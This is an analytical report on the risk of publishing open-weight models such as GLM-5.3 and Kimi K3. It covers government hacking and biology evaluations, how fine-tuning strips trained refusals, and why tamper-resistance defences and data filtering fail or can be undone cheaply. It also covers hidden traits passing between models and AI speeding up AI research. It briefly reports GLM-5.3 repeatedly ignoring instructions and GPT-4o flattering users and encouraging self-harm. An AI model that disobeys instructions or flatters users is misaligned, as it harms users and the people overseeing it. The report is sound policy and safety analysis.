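Criminals who pay for a closed model don't get it at full strength. When British and American government testers compared Kimi K3 with closed models, they switched off the closed models' safeguards, which ordinary customers can't do. Supporters of publication sometimes include closed models in the baseline because criminals can pay for them, which makes a Chinese model that trails them by months seem to add no danger. A fairer baseline is what an attacker can get from a closed model with its safeguards on, perhaps by disguising requests or using a stolen account. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic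 report that the simple techniques that got past GLM-5.3's safeguards failed against protected Claude models. Anthropic was testing its own product, though, and a more determined attacker might do better.

A developer can also count future models when it estimates the risk its release adds. If a competitor is going to publish an equally capable model in three months, Z.ai's release adds only three months of extra risk. The arithmetic is sound, but the forecast it depends on can be self-fulfilling. If Z.ai and Moonshot each expect the other to publish, both can calculate a marginal risk near zero, and both will publish.

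A government could instead choose a fixed date, such as the start of 2026, and count everything published since then. The right baseline seems to depend on who is deciding. One company can affect only its own release, so it should compare its model with what is available today. A government could regulate all six releases in the example, so it should consider the whole 77%.

### How far open models trail closed ones

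The gap between open and closed models gives defenders time to prepare, so researchers usually measure it in months. They score an open model on a set of tests, then look up when a closed model first reached the same score.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated in July 2026 that these models were four to seven months behind in hacking. It based the estimate on two kinds of test. One was a set of 70 short tasks in skills such as finding flaws and breaking codes. The easiest need some technical background, and the hardest usually need ten years' experience in security. Each model had five attempts per task. GLM-5.2, published in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek's V4-Pro trailed by five months.

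AISI also tested the models in simulated networks. One, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network with about 20 machines. The full attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI considers this weaker evidence than the short tasks, because it has fewer networks and can't always tell whether a model got stuck because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller.

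CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 have similar hacking ability. It judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, so the gap in overall ability is about six months.

Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the method Barry used in October to estimate a gap of six to seven months for GLM-5.3's hacking ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its research on the subject, gives a shorter average gap for general ability, about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. The May gap was 8 points on Epoch AI's general index, a difference Epoch AI compares to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

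The shortest recent estimate of the lag, 93 days, is also for general ability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that puts old and new models on the same scale. On 3 December, the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and Claude Fable 5.2 led the index on 3 December with 368. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

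### Why the estimates differ

Some of the difference comes from measuring different abilities. By Epoch's figures, open models trail further in hacking than in general ability. But CAISI found that GLM-5.2 trails less in hacking than in general ability, so the choice of ability can't explain all of the difference.

The measured gap also depends on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, used 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public ones, but eight to ten months on private ones. A developer can train a model on published questions, or very similar ones, perhaps without meaning to, and this raises the model's score more than its ability. If Chinese developers do this more than American ones, or if it helps weaker models more, public tests will make the gap look too small.

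Estimates of how far open models lag also depend on the date of measurement. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November. By Raschka's method, the leading open model falls one day further behind every day until someone publishes a better one, so K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind by 3 December, although neither model had changed. The older K3 was 95 days behind at its release, and DeepSeek's R1 was 130.

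Raschka counts only closed models that the public can use and notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders in April, well before it sold a comparable model to everyone. The gap is longer when measured against the best model any company has, released or not, but nobody outside the companies knows how much longer.

Comparing models over several years is also difficult because an old test can't separate two models that both score 95%, and both may score close to zero on a very hard new one. SemiAnalysis therefore divides the history into eras and compares the early models on four benchmarks that helped define the state of the art at the time.

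None of these figures measures marginal risk directly. The gap estimates compare an open model with closed ones, while Moonshot's baseline compares it with other open models, and the two comparisons can give very different results. By Epoch's measure, GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind closed models in hacking, a gap no smaller than the one AISI had found for GLM-5.2. But by Z.ai's own figures, it more than doubled GLM-5.2's score on ExploitBench. The best closed models had improved very quickly, so an open model could stay just as many months behind them and still add a great deal to the hacking capability anyone could download.

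### Tests of Kimi K3

The joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3, from 23 July, is fairly reassuring. AISI and CAISI tested the model on 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages. The benchmark, ExploitBench, gives partial credit for progress, from triggering a crash to running the attacker's code on the victim's machine. K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, but never reached the last stage. The most capable models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, according to NIST, the American agency that houses CAISI.

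K3 did better in "The Last Ones", the simulated company network. It reached step 17 on average, while GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the best American models reached 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Four publicly released closed models had already completed it, the best of them in six or seven of ten attempts.

For security, the single success may matter more than the average, since an attacker can try again. If K3's true success rate is one in ten, an attacker who tries ten times has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. But one success is too few to estimate that rate well, and the simulated network has no defenders, and attacks on it set off no alarms. NIST concludes that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if somebody gives it initial access and directs it to attack. The safeguards did not stop K3 from attempting any of this.

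DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggested that the alarm about open models may exceed the threat, because K3 failed to run its own code on any of the 41 flaws. That was a reasonable reading of K3, but the assessment was preliminary, K3's hosting arrangements limited it to a few tests, and Z.ai published a much stronger hacking model about a month later.

### Tests of GLM-5.3

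CAISI reported on 17 September that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model at hacking. Anthropic published its own tests twelve days later. *GLM 5.3*, an article by Ariel Blanco for the web host Donweb, reports that in those tests GLM-5.3 built working exploits (programs that use a flaw to break in) in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview.

If GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview each had 410 attempts, they succeeded about 12% and 14% of the time. Chance could easily produce a difference that small, so this test can't confirm that Mythos Preview was better. *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026) also presents the two as close. The test measured the ability that led Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview in April.

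GLM-5.3 comes close to Mythos Preview at building exploits but does worse on broader measures such as Epoch's, possibly because Z.ai trained it on security tasks. Building exploits is only one part of an attack. In Irregular's simulations of whole attacks with many stages, GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 scenarios at least once. AsiaOne reports that this was Irregular's strongest result yet for an openly available model, though still behind the leading closed ones. In separate tests the model repeatedly ignored instructions, which makes it less useful to attackers but is also a safety problem for everyone else.

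Japan's AI Safety Institute published an evaluation on 30 October that gives some independent support to Anthropic's findings. It found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). This matches the rise in Z.ai's own ExploitBench figures. American, Japanese and Chinese organisations with quite different interests therefore agree that the model is a large step up for open weights.

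Epoch AI ran a test closer to a real attack. Firefox is open-source, so its developers publish the code for a security fix before the update reaches users. Anyone who reads the fix can try to work out which flaw it repairs and attack people who don't have the update yet. Epoch AI reported on 29 October that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each. The exploits required only one click from the victim.

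The test used a current, widely used browser, and it suggests that the time between publishing a fix and delivering it has become more dangerous. But skilled people could already do this work, so estimating the marginal risk also requires knowing what the same exploits would cost with GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 or a hired expert. GLM-5.3 made an existing kind of attack cheaper if GLM-5.2 could build the exploits for $3,000, but it made the attack available to people who had no access to it before if GLM-5.2 couldn't build them at any price.

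Fasano and colleagues conclude that GLM-5.3's lax safeguards significantly increase the hacking ability available to malicious people, though they add that the model can also help defenders. The evidence supports their conclusion about safeguards if GLM-5.3 is compared with a well-protected closed model. Compared with Kimi K3, which was also willing to attempt attacks, GLM-5.3 increased that ability mainly through its greater skill, and its weak safeguards added little.

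### Attacks outside the laboratory

On 24 November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), the attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold model access. The centre said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen.

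This is good evidence that criminals use open models. The timing also fits the release of GLM-5.3, whose weights came out at the end of August. But Kimi K3 had come out a month earlier, the tools around the models were improving, and some attackers were using resold access, which may well have been to closed models. The report doesn't separate these causes.

Price may matter as much as skill to an attacker. A long run in AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and only $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. Opus was better at attacking, but a criminal trying thousands of badly defended companies may prefer V4-Pro at a seventieth of the price. Such a criminal doesn't need the newest model. If most of the autumn's attacks were of this kind, older open models could have supported them, and withholding GLM-5.3 would have prevented few.

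Counts of software flaws are harder to interpret. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports more than 100,000 flaws recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. It cites the security company VulnCheck, which attributes most of the increase to AI and says that attackers still exploit about 1.4% of recorded flaws.

The number of exploited flaws has roughly doubled, even though the share that attackers exploit has stayed steady. At 1.4%, 100,000 recorded flaws include 1,400 exploited ones, while the same share of 2025's total would be fewer than 700. The final figure for 2026 could be higher, because attackers may need months to get to flaws that researchers recorded this autumn. But many of the newly recorded flaws now have fixes, and some would have gone unnoticed for years without AI.

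On 6 October, more than a month after the release of GLM-5.3's weights, Nathan Lambert observed that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Blanco reports that Lambert thought this weakened the case for banning open models. The lack of a publicly attributed attack does count against the most alarming predictions, which implied that serious harm would follow quickly.

But a month is a short time for detecting misuse. Companies often discover a break-in long after it happens, and investigators may never learn which model the attacker used, especially if the model ran on a private machine. If GLM-5.3 had helped with a serious attack in September, the public might well not have known by October.

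Defenders' successes are just as hard to count. One clear benefit is that Hugging Face used an open model, which Axios identifies as GLM-5.2, to investigate a break-in at the company. A full estimate of marginal risk would also have to subtract the attacks that failed because someone had already used GLM-5.3 to fix the flaw, and nobody can say how many there were.

The evidence supports attributing some attacks partly to open models as a group. It doesn't show how many of those attacks would have failed or never happened without open weights, and it is even less useful for judging how much danger GLM-5.3 added beyond that of GLM-5.2 and K3. Companies that host open models could provide better evidence if they kept records of suspected attacks and shared them with investigators. Police could also report which models they find on attackers' seized computers. Both methods would miss the most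 careful attackers.

### Biological weapons

Much less is known about biological risk, although the worst outcomes are far more serious. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, found that AI models outperformed experts with doctorates at answering open-ended biology and chemistry questions, writing laboratory procedures and working out why experiments failed. These results were for leading models in general, but open models were only four to eight months behind at the time.

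Two tests of GLM-5.2 suggest that its safeguards in biology are weak. CAISI found that the model blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models in the comparison. The non-profit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2 biology tasks that could serve either medicine or weapons, and the model refused none. GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on SaferAI's biology and hacking tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

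A model that answers harmful requests adds danger only if its help lets someone succeed who would otherwise fail. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as instructions. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 153 beginners tried a series of laboratory tasks relevant to work with viruses. Half could use AI models and the internet, and the rest only the internet. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the other group completed the core series, a difference that chance could easily explain. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, but not by enough to rule out chance.

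The trial is a reason not to infer practical danger from a model's good answers to written questions. But it tested models from mid-2025, and today's are much better. The participants were also beginners, while the people most able to use a model's help may be trained biologists who lack one particular skill.

The main outside tests of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 focused on hacking, so they are a poor guide to the models' biological knowledge. Z.ai can greatly improve a model's hacking ability without changing its knowledge of biology.

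Real-world evidence will help less with pandemic risk than with hacking. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an open release raises the yearly chance of a deliberate pandemic by one in 100,000, and that such a pandemic would kill ten million people. The release would add 100 expected deaths a year, which is a substantial risk. But a century without an attack would be almost as likely after the release as before it, so nobody could detect the change by counting attacks.

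Researchers would have to estimate the change from experiments instead. GLM-5.2 is already public, so the most relevant trial for GLM-6.0 would give one group of trained people the old model and another group the new one, and compare how well they perform on harmless laboratory tasks that need similar skills. Z.ai could run that trial with outside biologists before publishing the weights.

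## Whether safeguards survive publication

A developer could publish a very capable model with much less risk if its safeguards kept working after the download, but in tests so far they usually haven't. GLM-5.3's refusals were weak to begin with, but stronger ones would only have slowed a determined user, because anyone with the weights can train the model further.

Researchers have tried to make safeguards last after publication by making models resistant to later changes and by leaving dangerous material out of their training data. A developer can also test how dangerous a determined user could make a model before releasing it, and withhold the model if the risk is too high.

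### What stays on the developer's servers

The filters and account checks of a closed service are not part of the model's weights. A developer can publish its filters with the model, and honest hosts may well use them. But anyone running the model can easily switch them off (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*).

A closed developer can also undo its mistakes. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outside testers found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so the company restored an earlier version. It could not do the same for gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight model it published that August. Casper and colleagues say people download that model more than 3 million times a month.

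Published weights may even weaken the safeguards on closed models. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), attackers may be able to use an open model to find flaws that a similar closed model shares. The closed model's developer couldn't see them doing this.

### Why trained refusals don't last

After pre-training has given a model most of its knowledge, developers use post-training to teach it to refuse harmful requests. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, describes safety training as often acting like a "wrapper" around abilities the model still has. Further training can undo the refusals by changing only the wrapper, which takes far less work than teaching a model virology. People who fine-tune a model for ordinary purposes sometimes damage its refusals by accident. Others remove them on purpose, and Casper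 and colleagues count thousands of published language models with their safeguards trained away.

A model can retain an ability that no longer shows in its behavior. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one until the two behaved almost identically, even on Korean text. But when the researchers trained both models on Korean, the originally bilingual one learned it much faster. A developer could therefore question a model at length, find no sign of a dangerous skill, and still publish weights from which the skill is easy to recover.

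### Training a model to resist change

Developers can try to train a model so that harmful fine-tuning either makes little progress or ruins the model's general ability, leaving it useless to the attacker.

*A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) reviewed fifteen of these defences and tested six of them on four open models with seven or eight billion parameters. The defences' designers had usually tested them against a fixed amount of harmful training, but Zloczower and colleagues continued for longer. In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release. Most of the defences only delayed the attacker, though one kept harmfulness low on one model, and some models became more harmful only as they lost general ability.

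The developer is at a disadvantage because it must choose its defence before release, while the attacker can study the published model and then decide how long to train it. This may also explain why defences do so much better in their designers' tests than in other people's. Casper and colleagues found that papers proposing a defence often report that it withstands thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, each a single update of the weights. When other researchers attacked the same kinds of defence, the best withstood several hundred.

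*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found much the same in a broader test of 21 open models, including five that other researchers had specially hardened. The safeguards were removed from all 21, and each model kept at least 90% of its score on a test of general knowledge. Most of the models were small, with up to eight billion parameters. Nobody has shown that a model the size of Kimi K3 is easier or harder to protect against such attacks, though it costs more to retrain.

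### Leaving dangerous material out

If a model never learns a skill, an attacker has to teach it from the beginning, which should take more data and computing power than recovering a hidden ability.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known test of this idea, which came from Stella Biderman of EleutherAI. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, some on the full data and others on filtered data. Their filter first checked documents for words associated with biological threats, and more than 90% passed. In one version, a small language model then judged the rest. The strictest version discarded every document that failed the word check, about 8% of the pre-training collection. The two-stage filter used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

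The filtered models did about as well as unfiltered models on unrelated subjects. They did much worse on questions about biology that is harmless in itself but close to what a weapon-maker would need, scoring no better than chance on one version of the test. O'Brien and colleagues then trained them on the kind of text the filter had removed. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as the best defences added after training could withstand.

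That is a large improvement, but *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that anyone with suitable data could undo the *Deep Ignorance* filter for less than $100 of computing time. O'Brien and colleagues had anticipated this objection and argued that the data would be the real obstacle. The dataset and tests they used cost more than $200,000 to make, even though they cover fairly harmless material. Dangerous material should be harder to collect, because only experts can write or even recognise it.

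In their own experiments, Maiwald and colleagues left all virus proteins out of the training data for models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. The filter worked, and worked better in larger models. But most virus sequences are public, so the missing data is easy to get, and further training on it restored the lost ability for at most about $80.

Larger models cost more to restore. Maiwald and colleagues think the cost could become a serious obstacle at much larger sizes, but that seems unlikely at the size of the current Chinese models. In the protein experiments, a model 20 times larger cost roughly 30 to 80 times as much to restore. If that trend continued, restoring a model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token would cost roughly $3,000 to $14,000 in computing time and require a much larger cluster.

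The results for language models are more encouraging in one respect. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, did only as well on medical text as an unfiltered model given one seven-thousandth of the training. When they filtered whole documents, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. Both methods became more effective as the models grew. But larger models needed less retraining to recover, relative to their original training, which is the opposite of what Maiwald and colleagues found with proteins. It isn't clear how either result applies to a model a thousand times larger.

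OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss shows that a mild filter may do very little. The company filtered hazardous biology out of the training data and roughly halved the data it took from several biology collections. The model still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a comparable OpenAI model without that reduction, perhaps because the remaining data was enough to teach the subject.

A newer method keeps the dangerous skill but stores it separately. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) added small modules to a model and directed what it learned about virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language into separate modules. A developer could delete the virology module before publishing the weights and keep the complete model for vetted researchers. In models with up to five billion parameters, deleting a module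 worked about as well as filtering the training data. However, the test of whether retraining could restore the skill was fairly gentle, using about half a million tokens compared with 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*.

These methods work best for subjects with clear boundaries. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering can remove knowledge of a whole scientific field, but does not reliably remove a tendency such as willingness to help with harmful requests. They consider it an open question whether filtering can separate attack from defence in computer security. Moonshot's attempt with Kimi K3.1 Pro left most of the model's new hacking skill in place. Roland and colleagues included cybersecurity, but they measured how well the model predicted research papers on the subject, which is a very different task from breaking into a network.

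### Documents, tools and reasoning

Removing information from a model's training data doesn't by itself stop the model from using that information when a user supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and tested models on them with and without the relevant summary. The filtered models did badly without the summary but well with it. A defence added after training stopped the models from using the summaries, but no defence held when the researchers both supplied documents and trained the models further.

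This matters less if the documents are easy to find, because a person could read them without the model, but more if the model can find, combine and apply material that its user wouldn't understand. Human experts search their own field better than beginners do, so a model that knows no virology may also be worse at using virology papers. Casper and colleagues say that, as far as they know, nobody has tested this directly in large models.

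There is even less evidence on whether a frontier model could work out the missing knowledge by reasoning, because the filtered language models in these experiments had at most seven billion parameters. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples a filter misses, or from a handful that a user supplies through a search tool. If so, filtering could become less effective again at very large sizes.

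Hacking is probably the hardest case for safeguards, because ordinary programming skill carries over to it. Much of what a model needs to attack a program is in the program's own code, which the attacker can give the model. The person who downloads the weights also chooses the harness, the software surrounding the model. Hanna Foerster, a computer scientist at Cambridge, told Hall that much of the danger lies in this software.

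### Testing for the worst case

Testing a model with a safeguard switched on is a poor guide to what people will be able to do after publication if the safeguard won't last. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI therefore used its own training methods to make the model as dangerous as it could in biology and hacking. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes these tests, which simulated an attacker with technical expertise, specialist data and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

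The model's refusals fell to nearly zero without harming its general ability. The modified model scored one point higher than OpenAI's closed model o3 on one of OpenAI's biology tests and lower on the others. It did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, and it scored below o3 overall in hacking. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" level of risk, which in biology means giving a beginner meaningful help in creating a known threat.

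OpenAI also asked how much gpt-oss would add to what people could already download. On most biology tests, some other open model already scored about as well as the released gpt-oss. The modified version usually scored a little higher than the other open models, but Wallace and colleagues had not given those models the same extra training, so the comparison probably overstated the relative danger of gpt-oss. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), an internal safety group reviewed the tests and agreed that the model had not reached the High level in either field.

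Although a test like this can show that a model is dangerous, it can't prove that one is safe, because it measures only what one team achieved with the methods of the time. Attackers can use better methods and tools that appear after publication. OpenAI also didn't test for self-improvement, because it considered gpt-oss far from a dangerous level and thought a little more training was unlikely to change that. Z.ai could not reasonably assume the same of GLM-6.0.

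Even so, worst-case testing, unlike the other defences, can give a developer a reason to stop before the weights are published. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls it a necessary step before an open release and says that auditors need full access to the weights to do it. When Casper and colleagues published their survey in August 2026, OpenAI's gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model they knew of whose developer had reported such a test.

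### When earlier models wrote the data

Developers already filter web pages they didn't write, so a company can also filter text that a model wrote. It even has some advantages with this text. Z.ai, for example, decides what to ask its models for and can record which model produced each document. The difficulty is recognising what the text will teach a model trained on it.

Rathi and Radford labelled their data with models far more capable than the ones they were training. A company at the frontier may have no such model. If GLM-5.4 labels the data for GLM-6.0, it may miss material that only the stronger model can use. Even a small rise in labelling errors made Rathi and Radford's filter much less effective. A developer can compensate by removing everything doubtful, but then the model also loses useful knowledge. Roland and colleagues' modules may help, since they worked much better than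 filtering when only part of the data had labels.

Some traits may pass from one model to another through text that contains no visible sign of them, as in the experiment with owls and number sequences. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026), a model told to love a particular animal paraphrased ordinary text. A second model trained on the paraphrases became up to 19 percentage points more likely to prefer that animal, even when the text expressed dislike of it. Filtering the paraphrases by meaning would not have removed any of them.

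Researchers disagree about how far this effect extends. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. If that is right, the risk is lower for a company that trains all of a model's weights. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, found a possible way to detect the hidden signal by examining how the data would change a model's weights, rather than the data's content. All of these experiments concern preferences and similar traits, so they don't show that a model can learn to write exploits from unrelated text.

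A model can regain a skill more directly by training on permitted material closely related to that skill. Maiwald and colleagues gave their largest filtered model further training on non-viral proteins only. This closed 63% of the original gap in predicting how mutations affect viral proteins on one set of tests, and 33% on a separate set with no close relatives in the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, by contrast, training on ordinary encyclopedia articles restored none of the missing biology. Z.ai's programming environments are much closer to hacking than an encyclopedia is to virology. In reinforcement learning, the model also learns from its own attempts, so there may be no document for a filter to remove.

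Training a new model on another model's output can also fail to pass on a suppressed skill. Lee and colleagues first suppressed a skill in one model, then trained a new model with random weights to imitate it. The new model acquired the wanted abilities and was much slower than the first to relearn the unwanted one, in some cases almost as slow as a model never trained on the relevant data. In small experiments, a variant of the method matched perfect data filtering with 60% to 80% of the computing power, and needed labels for only 0.01% of the pre-training data.

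Z.ai could try something similar by suppressing dangerous skills in GLM-5.4 before using it to write training data for a new base model. The new model would have to start with new weights, because one built from GLM-5.4's weights could keep the suppressed skills. Z.ai would also have to give up using its best hacking model as a teacher, although security tasks are part of what made GLM-5.3 good at finding flaws. It would still need a worst-case test of the finished model, which works the same way whether people or machines wrote the training data.

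## What changes when a published model can help build its successor

If GLM-6.0 can do much of the work of training a model, as Z.ai hopes, anyone who downloads it will get some of what they need to build a stronger one. How far they could get depends on what they already have and on what the weights contain.

### What the weights contain and what they leave out

Anyone who downloads a model's published weights gets its skills, including any skill at writing training code, designing practice tasks and finding mistakes in another model's work. They also avoid having to repeat its pre-training, which takes a great deal of computing. A common rule of thumb is that pre-training takes six calculations per token for each parameter used. Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro, which share their pre-training, use about 104 billion parameters per token. If Moonshot trained on 28.5 trillion tokens, as Z.ai did for GLM-5,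 the pre-training took about 1.8 × 10²⁵ calculations. One H100, an Nvidia chip that researchers often use as a unit of computing, would need roughly 12 million hours to do that at 40% of its top speed, and a laboratory with 1,000 H100s would need about 17 months.

The download leaves out most of what the developer used to make the model. Z.ai would keep its environments, verifiers, generated data, cluster software and records of failed experiments, as well as its engineers' experience. Developers value this knowledge. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks in 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information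 that could accelerate other AI developers".

A capable team can rebuild some of the missing parts. The makers of Frontis-MA1, a small Chinese model for AI research, skipped pre-training by starting from Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, according to 新智元's *硅谷百亿美金押注「AI造AI」，清华系创业团队反手把模型开源了！* (2026). They collected about 11,000 Kaggle competitions and kept the 2,240 that passed checks on licensing, quality and whether the tasks would run. They then published their weights, environments and training software, so the next team can skip that work too. If Z.ai did the same with GLM-6.0, it would reveal much more of its method than it would by publishing the weights alone.

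Downloading a model does not provide the computing power to train its successor, however. OpenRSI, a project that tests research agents on realistic model-building jobs, lists 18,432 H100-hours for one run of a pre-training task whose largest model has about 2.5 billion parameters. It lists 20,864 for one reinforcement learning run on a model with 122 billion parameters. Assuming a rental price of $2.50 per H100-hour, the reinforcement learning run costs about $52,000. Researchers usually need more than one run, and a hundred would cost around $5 million, for a model less than a twentieth of K3's size.

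### Who could build on a published model

OpenAI and Anthropic would gain the least from GLM-6.0, because they have stronger models of their own. Moonshot and DeepSeek already have engineers, environments and large clusters, so they would gain only if GLM-6.0 were better at AI research than their own models, and only until they caught up.

A government or large company with plenty of chips but no strong model would gain much more. It could skip pre-training and use the model to do some of the work of specialists it can't hire. It would still lack good training environments and people who know which experiments are worth running. This kind of downloader is also the most likely to build a dangerous successor without an experienced safety team.

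A criminal group would lack nearly everything it needs to build a successor. With 64 H100s, repeating K3's pre-training would take it about 22 years. But the group has no reason to build a better general model if it can train a published one to be better at a single crime. Hacking suits reinforcement learning because a computer can check whether an exploit worked. Today the group would need somebody who knows how to build training environments and keep a training run stable, but a self-trained model might do much of that work. The group would still have to pay for the chips, but training a published model for one crime seems much more likely than building a successor to GLM-6.0.

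### The speed-up and its limits

Suppose AI does a share f of a research project k times faster, and the rest takes as long as before. The whole project then runs faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f / k)

If AI does 60% of the work (f = 0.6) and does it 10 times faster (k = 10), the project speeds up by a factor of 1 / (0.4 + 0.06), or about 2.2. Even if AI did its share instantly, the project would run only 2.5 times faster, because the other 40% would take just as long.

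Much of that other 40% may consist of waiting for experiments to run. A project might take a large laboratory 100 days, with 60 for thinking, programming and analysis and 40 for experiments. A model that does the first part ten times faster would shorten the project to 46 days. A laboratory with as many researchers but a quarter of the chips would need 160 days for the same experiments, so its project would take 220 days without the model and 166 with it, which is still longer than the large laboratory needed without the model. Downloading the same model would make the large laboratory 2.2 times faster but the small one only 1.3 times faster.

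This formula can understate the gain, because a good research agent may need fewer experiments or use less compute for each one. It can also overstate the gain, because the agents run on chips that the laboratory could have used for experiments.

In another common model, extra researchers can partly make up for missing chips. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses researcher Ryan Greenblatt's version, in which software progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times research computing to the power 0.45. If AI multiplies the small laboratory's labour by ten, the laboratory, with a quarter of the computing, progresses 10^0.55 × 0.25^0.45, or about 1.9 times, as fast as the large laboratory did without AI. The first calculation gave a slower rate. The small laboratory still progresses only about half as fast as a large laboratory that uses the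 same AI model.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily labour can replace computing power. With one way of fitting the data, it could do so easily, and with another it hardly could. It therefore remains unclear how much a self-trained model would help people who have few chips. Chip controls would be a strong protection if labour can hardly replace computing power, and a much weaker one if it easily can.

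### Evidence that AI research is getting faster

METR's assessment of Anthropic is the best public evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research. METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing and headcount. It estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

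The main public measurement is an index of benchmark scores, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before. Other reasonable ways of analysing the same data give figures between 1.1 and 2.9, and the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. The redacted evidence may be stronger, but outsiders can't check it.

METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's researchers are confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, and that they found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more of it over the next year. Tadepalli replies that the chips used for experiments matter as well as those used for training. If AI lets researchers test more ideas, a company has good reason to buy more chips for experiments, and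 counting those chips reduces AI's share to less than half. Someone who downloads an open-weight model doesn't get the extra chips, and so should expect a smaller gain than Anthropic's.

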